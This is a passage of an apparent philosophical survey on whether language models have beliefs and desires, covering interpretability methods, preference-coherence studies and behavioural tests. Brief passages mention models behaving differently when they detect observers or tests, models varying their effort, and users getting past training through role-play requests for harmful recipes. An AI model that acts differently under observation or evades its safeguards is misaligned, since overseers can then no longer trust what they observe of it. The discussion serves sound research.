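In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how such features affect one another. They built a substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku out of features that are easier to label, then followed the effects of these features as the model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features connected with Dallas activated features connected with Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". With features for Georgia, it answered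 "Atlanta".

This causal chain follows the steps of an inference: Dallas is in Texas, the capital of Texas is Austin, so the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. It is also the kind of evidence needed in Inspector Clouseau's case, because it shows that a particular piece of information contributed to the conclusion on this occasion. A list of the model's answers wouldn't have shown this, since a model could have stored "Austin" as the answer to that exact question. Successfully editing the fact wouldn't have shown it either, since an edit can work in places where the fact isn't stored.

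Still, the evidence has limits. The researchers also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so the model was partly inferring the answer and partly associating the two cities. The substitute model only approximates the original, and the method doesn't explain why the original's attention components pass information where they do. The researchers estimated that they gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also grouped and named the features by hand. Replacing the features they called "Texas" shows that those features matter to the answer, but not whether they stand for the state itself or for anything connected with it.

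### When an algorithm describes a network

The Dallas case is persuasive because steps in the network match steps in an argument. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an exact account of such a match. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a systematic way to translate states and changes in the network into states and changes in the algorithm, so that

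*translate(run the network after a change) = run the algorithm after the matching change*

One of their examples is an algorithm that takes four digits, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two are the same and whether the last two are the same, and outputs 1 if the two results agree. In a network that implements it, two hidden units process the first pair of digits, *a* and *b*. One has the activation max(0, *a* − *b*) and the other max(0, *b* − *a*). The two activations are equal exactly when the digits are, so together these units encode whether *a* and *b* are the same.

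Suppose the network is given the digits 1, 1, 0, 1. The first pair match and the second pair don't, so the answers disagree and the output is 0. We then run it again on the same digits, but replace the activations of the first two units with those they have when the first pair is 1, 0. In the algorithm, both answers are now "no", so they agree and the output changes to 1. If the network's output changes in the same way for every such replacement, the algorithm describes how the network works as well as what it outputs.

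Geiger and colleagues also show that the same system can be divided in different ways. For example, a device might have one part that holds the answer about the first pair and another that holds the final output, but no part for the second pair. We can still recover the answer about the second pair by checking whether the other two agree. If "yes" is 1 and "no" is −1, we are again multiplying two values, as when we work out a disc's colour from its owner and the turn.

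Causal abstraction is partly a response to an old problem. In the 1960s, some philosophers thought that a physical system implements a computation if its states can be mapped onto those of the computation in the right order. Putnam later argued that, by this standard, every ordinary object implements every simple program, because someone can always choose a suitable mapping after the fact. Under causal abstraction, the mapping must also correctly predict what would happen after an intervention.

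But this requirement isn't enough if the mapping can be as complicated as we like. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, almost any network can then be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm. One of their examples was the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Language models with random weights couldn't do this task, but the mappings still matched them to an algorithm for it and predicted the effects of interventions with 100% accuracy. A powerful mapping can decode the input sentence from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and select activations that produce the required output. This generalizes the earlier worry about nonlinear probes.

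Allowing only simple mappings, such as linear ones, would exclude the random networks, but it assumes that real networks encode information simply. Sutter and colleagues call the choice of how tightly to restrict mappings a dilemma, because researchers may miss real structure if the limits are strict and find structure everywhere if they are loose. Geiger and colleagues think researchers can make the most progress by considering generalisation and prediction. A mapping that correctly predicts what a network will do in unfamiliar cases deserves more trust than one that fits only the cases used to find it.

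### Whether mechanism can settle content

Even the right mapping wouldn't by itself show what a state is about. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the part or pattern inside the system, from its content. Researchers often use "feature" for both. Causal experiments can show which vehicle affects the output, but we need a further theory to explain why it represents cats and not dogs or cat-shaped things. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts, since biologists explain an animal by its organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know.

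Li and colleagues needed the idea of a board before they could look for one, and nobody would find "Texas" in a list of activations without connecting them to texts about Texas. But once researchers propose a content, evidence from inside the network can count against it. Tests on negated statements showed that the early truth probes hadn't found truth, and a simple description in terms of black and white did not fit the Othello network well. Like the further outputs available to the finder of the arithmetic machine, internal evidence excludes many readings but leaves some that no experiment on the network can distinguish.

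A strict interpretationist may say that this is still interpretation, only with more data. That is true of Lewis's interpreter, who considers every physical fact about Karl, but not of one who is limited to outward behaviour. If a network represents the board correctly but makes an illegal move, an interpreter who sees only its moves would infer that it is wrong about the position. He would have no reason to suspect that it had tracked the discs correctly and failed to use the result.

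### Recording a system's attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that researchers need to know more than which concepts are active in a system. If the concept of war is active, they also need to know whether the system believes that there is a war or is trying to start one. The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* describes his central goal of "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the record might include the goal of winning, the 0.8 probability it assigns to winning if it moves its queen to f8, and the resulting goal of making that move.

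Chalmers suggests two principles for assigning contents to internal states. Under the information principle, a state represents whatever it reliably varies with, and under the use principle, it represents whatever fits the way the system uses it. Probes mainly provide evidence about what a state varies with, while causal tracing mainly provides evidence about how the system uses it. The Othello experiments combined both kinds of evidence, and the comparison between the full board and the set of legal moves shows that the two kinds can support different contents.

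The Decoder reports that Chalmers thinks no current method can produce a thought log. Causal tracing and probes are largely limited to states that resemble beliefs. Features usually correspond to concepts, such as a bridge, rather than whole propositions, such as that the bridge is red. A chain of thought contains whole propositions but is often unreliable. A complete log would be impossible because a system could have infinitely many attitudes, so Chalmers proposes recording only those that are active or especially important. He also suggests logging a system's reasons for each attitude, which would be even harder because the log would have to distinguish the reasons that produced an attitude from those that merely supported it.

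Chalmers doesn't require the system to be conscious. He is willing to speak of "generalized propositional attitudes" even in a thermostat, which has a goal and keeps track of the temperature. This makes the project easier to begin, but it also opens it to Jonathan Bennett's objection to attributing goals to thermostats.

### Neurons as reasons

*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) presents its method as a first step towards what Chalmers wants. The method treats each neuron as a reason for or against propositions, much as black clouds are a reason to think it will rain. One neuron can be a reason for several propositions, with a different strength for each.

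The method starts with a set of situations, or "possible worlds", such as a sample of images with their labels. A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true, so "the image shows a 3" is the set of all the images of 3s. The researchers record the neuron's activation in each world. They then take some initial probabilities for the worlds, multiply the probability of each one by *e* raised to the power of the activation there, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The strength of the neuron as a reason for a proposition is

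*strength = ½ log(odds afterwards / odds before)*

Suppose there are four equally likely images, two of 3s and two of 7s. A neuron's activation is 2 for both 3s and 0 for both 7s. Before we take the neuron into account, the odds that the image shows a 3 are even. Afterwards, they are *e*² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, so the neuron is a reason for the proposition that the image shows a 3, with a strength of ½ × 2 = 1. It is an equally strong reason against the proposition that the image shows a 7, with a strength of −1.

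Hornischer and Leitgeb also give a purely logical reading, on which a neuron stands for the set of worlds where its activation is positive. If a second neuron is positive in every world where the first is, then the first neuron's proposition entails the second's. One can therefore read logical relations between contents from a table of activations, but only relative to the sampled worlds.

To test whether these reasons affect a network's output, they used a network that recognises handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy. For images of each digit, they took the twenty neurons in a hidden layer that counted most strongly against that digit and pushed their activations far in the opposite direction. For every digit except 1, the network changed its answer every time. Making it choose a particular wrong digit was harder, and worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits. Changing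 twenty neurons so drastically could disrupt the network in other ways, so getting it to choose a particular digit is better evidence that the reasons were the right ones than just changing its answer.

Hornischer and Leitgeb describe the selection of worlds as the main conceptual choice in their method. If we replace the two 7s in the small example with 8s, and the neuron's activation is 2 for these as well, its strength as a reason for "the image shows a 3" falls from 1 to 0, even though the neuron has not changed. It may have been responding all along to a curve that 3s and 8s share, which the first set of images could not reveal. For a language model, the possible situations include every text anyone might give it, so any sample is likely to leave out some that would change the interpretation.

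## Reading a chat model's beliefs and desires from behaviour

People usually speak for reasons. Someone asks a stranger the way to the station because she wants to get there and believes he may know. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, asks whether chatbots also answer us for reasons or just produce text mechanically, like a printer. He points out that human speech comes from a mechanism too, so having a mechanism doesn't settle the question. An interpretationist would try to settle it from the chatbot's behaviour.

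Suppose a user asks a chat model to plan a walking holiday, and it writes an itinerary. She mentions a bad knee, and it replaces the steep days with flat ones. She asks for the plan in Welsh, and it switches to Welsh. If the model has desires, which one would explain all three responses?

### Three things a chatbot might want

In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman choose among hypotheses about ChatGPT's desires according to which best explains its behaviour.

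One hypothesis is that the model wants to predict text, since most of its training rewarded prediction. By itself, this explains little about the bad knee. To work out what the model will do, we have to ask which text is likely to come next, and the answer is whatever a helpful assistant would write, so the explanation comes entirely from the assistant's aims. The hypothesis also makes a bad prediction. What a model writes affects what comes next, so a system that wanted its predictions to be right could steer every conversation towards something easy to predict, such as the alphabet repeated endlessly, but chat models don't do this.

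A desire to be helpful would explain the itinerary, the flat routes and the Welsh. But the model would probably refuse to help the same user forge a prescription, so we have to add a desire to avoid harm. Each added desire makes the hypothesis fit more of the data but predict less, so an interpreter should add one only if it explains many refusals, not just the one that prompted it.

The model may instead want to play a character. This hypothesis predicts the same behaviour as helpfulness as long as the character is a helpful assistant. The two predict different behaviour when a user asks the model to play a poisoner in a detective story and then, within the story, asks for a recipe that works. A model that wanted above all to stay in character would give the recipe, while one that wanted to help without doing harm would either leave it out and keep up the poisoner's voice, or step out of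 the story. Developers train chat models to behave in the second way, though users have often found ways round the training. An interpreter also has to explain those failures, perhaps as mistakes about what the user wanted.

### Desires and tectonic plates

Goldstein and Lederman call their view objective interpretationism and explain it by comparing psychology with geology. Tectonic plates exist if and only if they belong to the best theory of geology, which they do if and only if they help explain the geological data. In psychology the data are behaviour, so on their view a chatbot wants to be helpful if and only if that desire belongs to the best theory of its behaviour. This doesn't depend on whether anybody chooses to treat the chatbot as an agent. We learned of plates through a theory but still regard them as real, not just "as if" objects, and Goldstein and Lederman see no reason to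 regard desires differently. They also hold that the best theory of behaviour needn't mention structured internal representations.

The weights don't make a theory of the model's beliefs and desires redundant, just as particle physics doesn't make geology redundant. One could object that the weights already give a better theory, since someone with enough time could calculate every output from them, but the calculation wouldn't show what the flat routes have in common with the Welsh. A list of neural causes for the man who wanted his hat would have the same limitation.

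A more serious difficulty is that geologists believe in plates partly because plates push against one another and cause earthquakes, whereas it is less clear how a desire to help could cause anything if it needs no internal state of its own. This matters to anyone who agrees with Davidson that acting on a reason differs from merely having one. Goldstein and Lederman could answer that the desire is a feature of the whole system, as the chess program's wish to get its queen out early was. That answer still lets the desire explain the behaviour, but it doesn't yet show how a system with two such desires could act on only one of them.

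### Choosing between a library and a frog

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, tests whether a large set of a model's choices are consistent with one another, rather than explaining conversations after the event, when an interpreter can pick the ones that suit her. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, showed a model two at a time and had it answer "A" or "B" to indicate which it preferred. A pair might be "A village gets clean water" and "A town's library reopens". The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked about a selection.

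They then looked for a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes have higher ones. Since a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each outcome an average utility, *μ*, and a variance, *σ²*, for how much its utility fluctuates. The chance that the model prefers the first outcome to the second is then

*P = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))*

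where *Φ* converts a number into a probability by means of the bell curve. Suppose that clean water has an average utility of 1, the library 0 and the recovery of a rare frog −1, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should choose the water over the library 84% of the time, and the library over the frog 84% of the time. It should also choose the water over the frog 98% of the time, which researchers can check against its answers. The fit is therefore holistic, because each choice bears on what the model should say about other pairs.

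If a model prefers the water to the library, the library to the frog and the frog to the water, its preferences are intransitive. No utility function fits them, because the water would need a higher utility than itself. Three outcomes allow eight patterns of preference, two of them intransitive, so a model that answered at random would produce an intransitive triple a quarter of the time. Mazeika and colleagues reported a rate below 1% in the largest models. They also checked whether the models valued gambles consistently. In the example, an even chance of the water or the library should have a utility of 0.5.

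More capable models were more coherent in these ways. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that capable models have value systems of their own and don't merely parrot opinions. Probes could also recover much of the utility function from the larger models' activations.

But transitivity is easy to achieve. A model that always chose the shorter description would never produce a circular triple, and neither would one that always chose the more cheerful wording. A utility function would fit either model very well, and a probe could probably find it in the activations, but it would measure length or cheerfulness. To show that the fitted utilities measure how much the model wants each outcome, researchers have to check whether the utilities stay the same when the same outcomes are reworded, and whether they explain anything besides answers to this kind of question.

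### When the question changes the answer

Language models often favour an option because of its position, as they did when Turpin and colleagues made A the answer to every example. Mazeika and colleagues allowed for this by asking each question in both orders and averaging the results. But the average can hide a strong position effect. If a model chooses water 90% of the time when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, the average is 60%, a mild preference for water, although position affects the answer far more than water does. A model that always answered "A" would average 50% for every option and so appear indifferent between them all.

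The study's best-known result is that GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that models' answers to surveys of values were highly unstable across formats. When they revisited the comparisons between countries and let GPT-4o give a neutral answer, its apparent preference largely disappeared.

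A defender could say that a forced choice reveals slight preferences that neutral answers hide, just as someone who insists they like two cousins equally may still always phone the same one first. But interpretationists must count the neutral answers as behaviour too. If they conclude that GPT-4o values Japanese lives ten times as highly, they have to explain why it gives neutral answers when it is free to state that preference, perhaps by pointing to training in tact. Small effects of wording may be enough to explain why its forced choices leaned one way if it has no such preference.

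In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) used games from economics in which a model divides money between itself and someone else. Most models favoured equal shares. When the wording hid the social setting, their choices moved towards keeping more for themselves. In a more complicated task, accepting or refusing job offers, some models' choices didn't fit any consistent set of preferences.

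These shifts don't all count equally against the claim that models have desires. A sensible agent could care whether another person is in a game, but not whether the labels A and B are swapped. A woman who shares a cake equally with a colleague, but eats all of it when she is alone, isn't being inconsistent. So before calling a model inconsistent, an interpreter has to decide which differences between two prompts ought to matter to it, and that decision is already part of interpreting it.

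### Working for what one prefers

Someone who wants an outcome will usually do something to get it. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes an experiment that tested whether models do the same. The models could vary the quality of their writing, and did so when the prompt urged them to make an effort, gave them a role to play or suggested that the result would be harmful. The quality didn't change when better work would bring about outcomes that the models had reported preferring in paired choices. The post concludes that paired choices are no evidence of values that motivate behaviour as human values do.

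The models' response to urging shows that they weren't already doing their best. Other explanations remain. A model may not have believed that the promised outcome would follow, or it may have wanted to do decent work whatever the reward, like a dentist who wouldn't drill more carefully if her favourite charity gained by it. The experiment had no human participants for comparison. When asked about this in the discussion below the post, the person who replied agreed that human data would be useful. They also thought it reasonable to worry that the models had recognised the test, but doubted that this had affected the results.

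The result is quite informative for the hypotheses about what a chatbot wants. If a system wants to help, play its part and avoid doing damage, we would expect it to be sensitive to instructions, roles and harm. The 500 outcomes may not be among the things it wants.

### Believing and merely accepting

The usual way to look for beliefs inside a network is to list the features of a belief and search for a state that has them. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) think this method is too fragile, because a state could have every feature on the list and still not be a belief.

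Their main example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's notion of acceptance. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A club treasurer who thinks that a grant will probably arrive may still budget on the assumption that it won't. The assumption guides what she does and has to be consistent with the rest of her budget, and assumptions of this kind could concern any subject. It would therefore be hard to distinguish acceptance from belief with a truth probe.

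Friedman and Duede distinguish belief, which responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, from acceptance, which changes with the practical stakes. If a friend asks the treasurer over dinner whether the grant will come, when little depends on her answer, she says "probably". An investigator should therefore vary the stakes and the evidence separately and observe how the answers change.

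Suppose a chat model says that a mushroom is safe when asked in a quiz, but tells a cook not to eat it. The model seems only to have accepted, not believed, that the mushroom was safe. But a steady belief could produce the same answers. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 that the mushroom is safe. If a right answer in the quiz earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, the expected value of saying "safe" is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If a good meal counts as 1 and a poisoning as −100, the expected value of recommending the mushroom is 0.9 − 10 = −9.1. The model should then answer differently although its opinion hasn't changed. To separate belief from acceptance, we would also have to ask what odds it would give in each setting and determine whether its answers are sincere.

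Researchers could also run the probe in both settings and see whether its output changes with the stakes. Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data for this would be a research task in itself, which is a practical obstacle. They want work on internals to continue, with tests of behaviour at its centre.

Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intentions. The philosopher Iwan Williams examined evidence about how a model writes a rhyming couplet. A model that has settled on "hat" as its last word often writes a line that would also suit "cat", and "cat" continues to influence the line. Williams took this as evidence against a real commitment to "hat". Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out a plan in a way that keeps a second plan available. Whether "cat" is a fallback or a sign of indecision depends on what the model would do if "hat" were ruled out, which we can't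 learn from a trace of one couplet.

Friedman and Duede compare the problem to one in neuroscience. Some fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric fields. Scientists watched these fish catch prey and learned that signals covering the whole fish were mostly communication, while prey produced narrower ones. This led them to apply narrow signals, which revealed a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

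A chat model's environment is mainly its conversation. Friedman and Duede suggest varying the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use and the earlier conversation. They cite an experiment by Geng and colleagues (2025) on the effects of earlier conversation. In one case, the researchers asked a model whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and gave it a choice between disposable and reusable cutlery. The models then debated, faced persuasion or read about their topics, and the researchers repeated the questions. Both the stated beliefs and the choices shifted. Geng and colleagues report a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion of moral dilemmas and questions about safety.

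Friedman and Duede think anyone can state this result without deciding whether the models had beliefs. They want tests to be severe, meaning a system would almost certainly fail them if the hypothesis were false. A single question about plastics is far from a severe test, because a model could give the expected answer for many reasons. They also accept that success in one context doesn't guarantee the same behaviour in another.

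### Complete access and scanty conduct

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) hold that a system with beliefs and desires needs both internal representations and robust dispositions to act, and they argue that language models meet key conditions for having internal representations. Friedman and Duede quote their observation that behavioural evidence about these models is much more limited than it is for people, but that "we have perfect internal access to LLMs". Goldstein and Levinstein therefore find the case for beliefs in language models easier to make on a representationalist theory of belief than on an interpretationist one.

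Their point about behaviour is reasonable. An interpreter of the treasurer can see what she buys, whom she avoids and whether she turns up on Thursdays, while a chatbot mostly writes. Models that can send emails and use other software give an interpreter more evidence. An interpreter can also restart a chatbot's conversation a thousand times with one word changed, which isn't possible with the treasurer.

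"Perfect internal access" would give an investigator a model's activations but not their contents, as the early truth probes showed. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that behavioural evidence also has a weakness, because a system might behave differently when it detects an observer. The same good answers could come from a desire to help or a desire to pass the test. An investigator would then have good reason to look for an internal state that distinguishes tests from ordinary use.

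In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) go further than Friedman and Duede by denying that discoveries about mechanism are either necessary or sufficient for detecting mental states. Friedman and Duede report that Cappelen and Dever imagine a module that constrains what a brain does without being part of its neural circuits. Someone who recorded every neuron would never discover the module, but couldn't explain the brain without it. This is a fair warning about recording neurons, but it applies less well to a network running on its own, because the weights, the input and the random choices among likely words determine everything the network writes. An investigator might describe these at the wrong level, but no module could exist outside them.

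### From answering to believing

Cappelen and Dever argue that chatbots such as ChatGPT are "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agents", with understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses "inflationist" for anyone who ascribes mental states to language models and "deflationist" for anyone who resists doing so. It notes that most people in the debate argue about one capacity at a time, unlike Cappelen and Dever.

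They begin with ordinary descriptions of what a chatbot does, such as answering a question or suggesting a route, and defend taking these descriptions literally. They then rely on connections between mental capacities. Answering a question implies knowing something, knowing something implies believing it, and acting implies intending. They conclude from a few such observations that the chatbot has the other capacities of a mind, though they set consciousness aside.

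This holistic argument also works in reverse. If answering a question implies belief, then someone who doubts that the chatbot believes anything should also doubt that it answered, in that sense of the word. A ticket machine tells us the fare, and few people conclude that it knows the fare. Cappelen and Dever have to show that the chatbot is different, and the best evidence is that its answers connect with so much else that it does, as in the bad knee example.

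Critics also argue that a chatbot lacks things a thinker needs, such as a body or a connection between its words and the world. Cappelen and Dever answer that the chatbot either has these things or doesn't need them, and they often point out how widely people's own capacities differ.

For desire, they use a list of typical features from the philosopher Timothy Schroeder and require a system to have enough of them. A system that desires something tends to act in ways it believes will bring that thing about, to notice information relevant to it, and to think it good. Other features concern pleasure, pain and what the system needs to survive. A chat model more easily meets the first group than the second. Even within the first group, the experiment on effort is evidence against a desire for the 500 outcomes, though not against a desire to help.

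### Beliefs in all but name

Chalmers proposes a way to use such descriptions without settling the dispute. On his account, a system has a quasi-belief or quasi-desire if interpreting it as having that belief or desire makes sense of its behaviour and helps to predict it. This is the interpretationist's test, but Chalmers leaves open whether a system that passes it has genuine beliefs and desires. Quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires can still help explain behaviour in some of the same ways.

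Interpretationists hold that a quasi-belief is simply a belief, while representationalists hold that whether it is one depends on what is inside the system. Both can agree that the chat model quasi-believes that the user has a bad knee and quasi-wants to spare it. Peacocke's body controlled from Mars would also have quasi-beliefs, but this is no longer a problem, because attributing quasi-beliefs to the body leaves open whether it has beliefs.

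DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects to both views. He argues that interpretationism attributes too much, since it would let us say that a robot vacuum wants to clean the flat, and that isn't what is going on in it. Quasi-attitudes avoid this problem, but in his view the explanations they give are psychological in name only, and they could distract researchers from rich states in AI systems that have no human counterpart. He would instead describe how a query selects from a system's information and produces an output. Something like belief adds an estimate of certainty, and something like desire adds a ranking of the possible outputs relative to a goal.

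The new vocabulary is less loaded, but we still have to specify which goal the outputs are ordered by. The three hypotheses we began with give three candidates for a chat model: helpfulness, fitness for a character and likelihood as text. The charge of hollowness is also too strong, because knowing that a model quasi-wants to spare the user's knee lets us predict that it will warn her about a staircase nobody has mentioned.

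### Sense learned from sensible people

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) favours ascribing beliefs and desires to language models in limited degrees. It counts belief and desire as "shallow" psychological concepts, which depend much less than "deep" ones on how a system works inside. Many sceptics hold that no such interpretation is needed because we already know what a language model does. The article quotes the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who calls a language model "just a statistical algorithm" that doesn't think or consider. It replies that this is often too quick, because a system can be described at several levels, including what it computes, by what procedure and in what hardware.

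A better sceptical argument concerns the evidence. When Haugeland's finder discovered that her machine's outputs made sense, the main alternative explanation was chance, which was extremely unlikely to produce sensible outputs. A chat model, however, has learned from an enormous amount of writing by people who mostly made sense. Suppose that coherent talk has a probability of 0.95 if the model has beliefs and 0.9 if it only reproduces patterns in human writing. Coherent talk then multiplies the odds in favour of beliefs by 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, so it is very weak evidence for them. The same applies to coherent preferences, since a model could pick up a fairly consistent ranking of outcomes from people who share one.

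The argument works against anyone who treats coherence as evidence of something inside the system. It is less effective against a strict interpretationist, who holds that having beliefs consists in behaving coherently, whatever the source of the coherence, since children also learn to talk coherently from other people. But the interpretationist still has to show that the model's coherence extends beyond talk and beyond situations that people have already written about.

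Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider the idea that models resemble photocopiers or printing presses, which pass on information without creating any. They defend it up to a point, since even newly generated text may inherit its meaning from the human text behind it. The idea is harder to defend when a model seems to refer to something with a new name. Suppose a user describes an unnamed footpath behind her house, and the model proposes "Heron Lane" and uses the name from then on. Nobody had used those words for that path before, so the model can't have borrowed the reference. If the model has beliefs and intentions, we can simply say that it introduced the name to refer to the path. Lederman and Mahowald point out that on an interpretationist view it can have them without being conscious. A sceptic can answer that the user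 gave the name its reference when she started using it. That is plausible if she uses the name in her reply, but less plausible if the model put it on a map and sent the map to her neighbours before she used it.

Others accept that talking about what a chatbot means is useful, but treat it as make-believe. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that the outputs are meaningful only within the fiction, but that people can still learn about the world from them.

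### Whose beliefs they would be

The attributions so far have all been to "the model", which could mean several things. One user may persuade a chatbot that governments should ban single-use plastics while another user, in a conversation that runs on the same weights, persuades it of the opposite. If the network is the believer, it contradicts itself so often that no interpreter could follow the principle of charity.

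Goldstein and Lederman therefore treat each conversation as roughly a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. They think it is a mistake to look for one set of attitudes that belongs to the model as a whole. On this view, only the agent in the long conversation changed its mind in the experiment by Geng and colleagues. The network did not, because its weights stayed the same and a new conversation would begin where the old one had begun.

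A third candidate is the character. Anthropic researchers set out the persona selection model in February 2026. It is roughly the view that a language model simulates a character called the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. The network would then be something like an author, which helps explain why one conversation can contain several sets of beliefs. If the user asks for a scene in which a thief thinks that the safe is empty and a detective knows that it isn't, the Assistant holds neither belief.

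*Three frameworks for AI mentality* answers some sceptics' conclusion that there is only a performance by arguing that playing a role usually presupposes someone who plays it. An actor who plays Macbeth has his own beliefs about the script and where the trapdoor is. If the network is the actor, we have to ask what it wants apart from its roles, and a desire to predict text was a poor explanation. If there is no actor, the comparison with the theatre is much less useful. Unlike Macbeth, the Assistant also answers people who aren't in the play and can book them real train tickets.

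Even so, the character may not be very stable. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes traits such as honesty in terms of patterns in a model's behaviour, and reports that some of these traits mirror the preceding interaction. If a chatbot seems suspicious and argumentative, an interpreter may therefore be learning mostly about the person who was talking to it.

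The choice of subject also affects how we interpret preference tests. When researchers ask each question in a fresh conversation, Goldstein and Lederman would count each answer as coming from a different agent, so the fitted utility function would describe a population. A population's combined preferences can be circular even if no member has circular preferences.

| Conversation | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
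|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Water | Library | Frog |
| 2 | Library | Frog | Water |
| 3 | Frog | Water | Library |

Each of these agents has a consistent ranking, but two out of three prefer the water to the library, two out of three prefer the library to the frog, and two out of three prefer the frog to the water, so their combined preferences form a cycle. The low rate of intransitive triples in large models therefore suggests that their conversations start with similar rankings, which could be a fact about the Assistant. Researchers could put all the questions to one agent by asking them in a single conversation, but the model might then be consistent only because its earlier answers were in the context.
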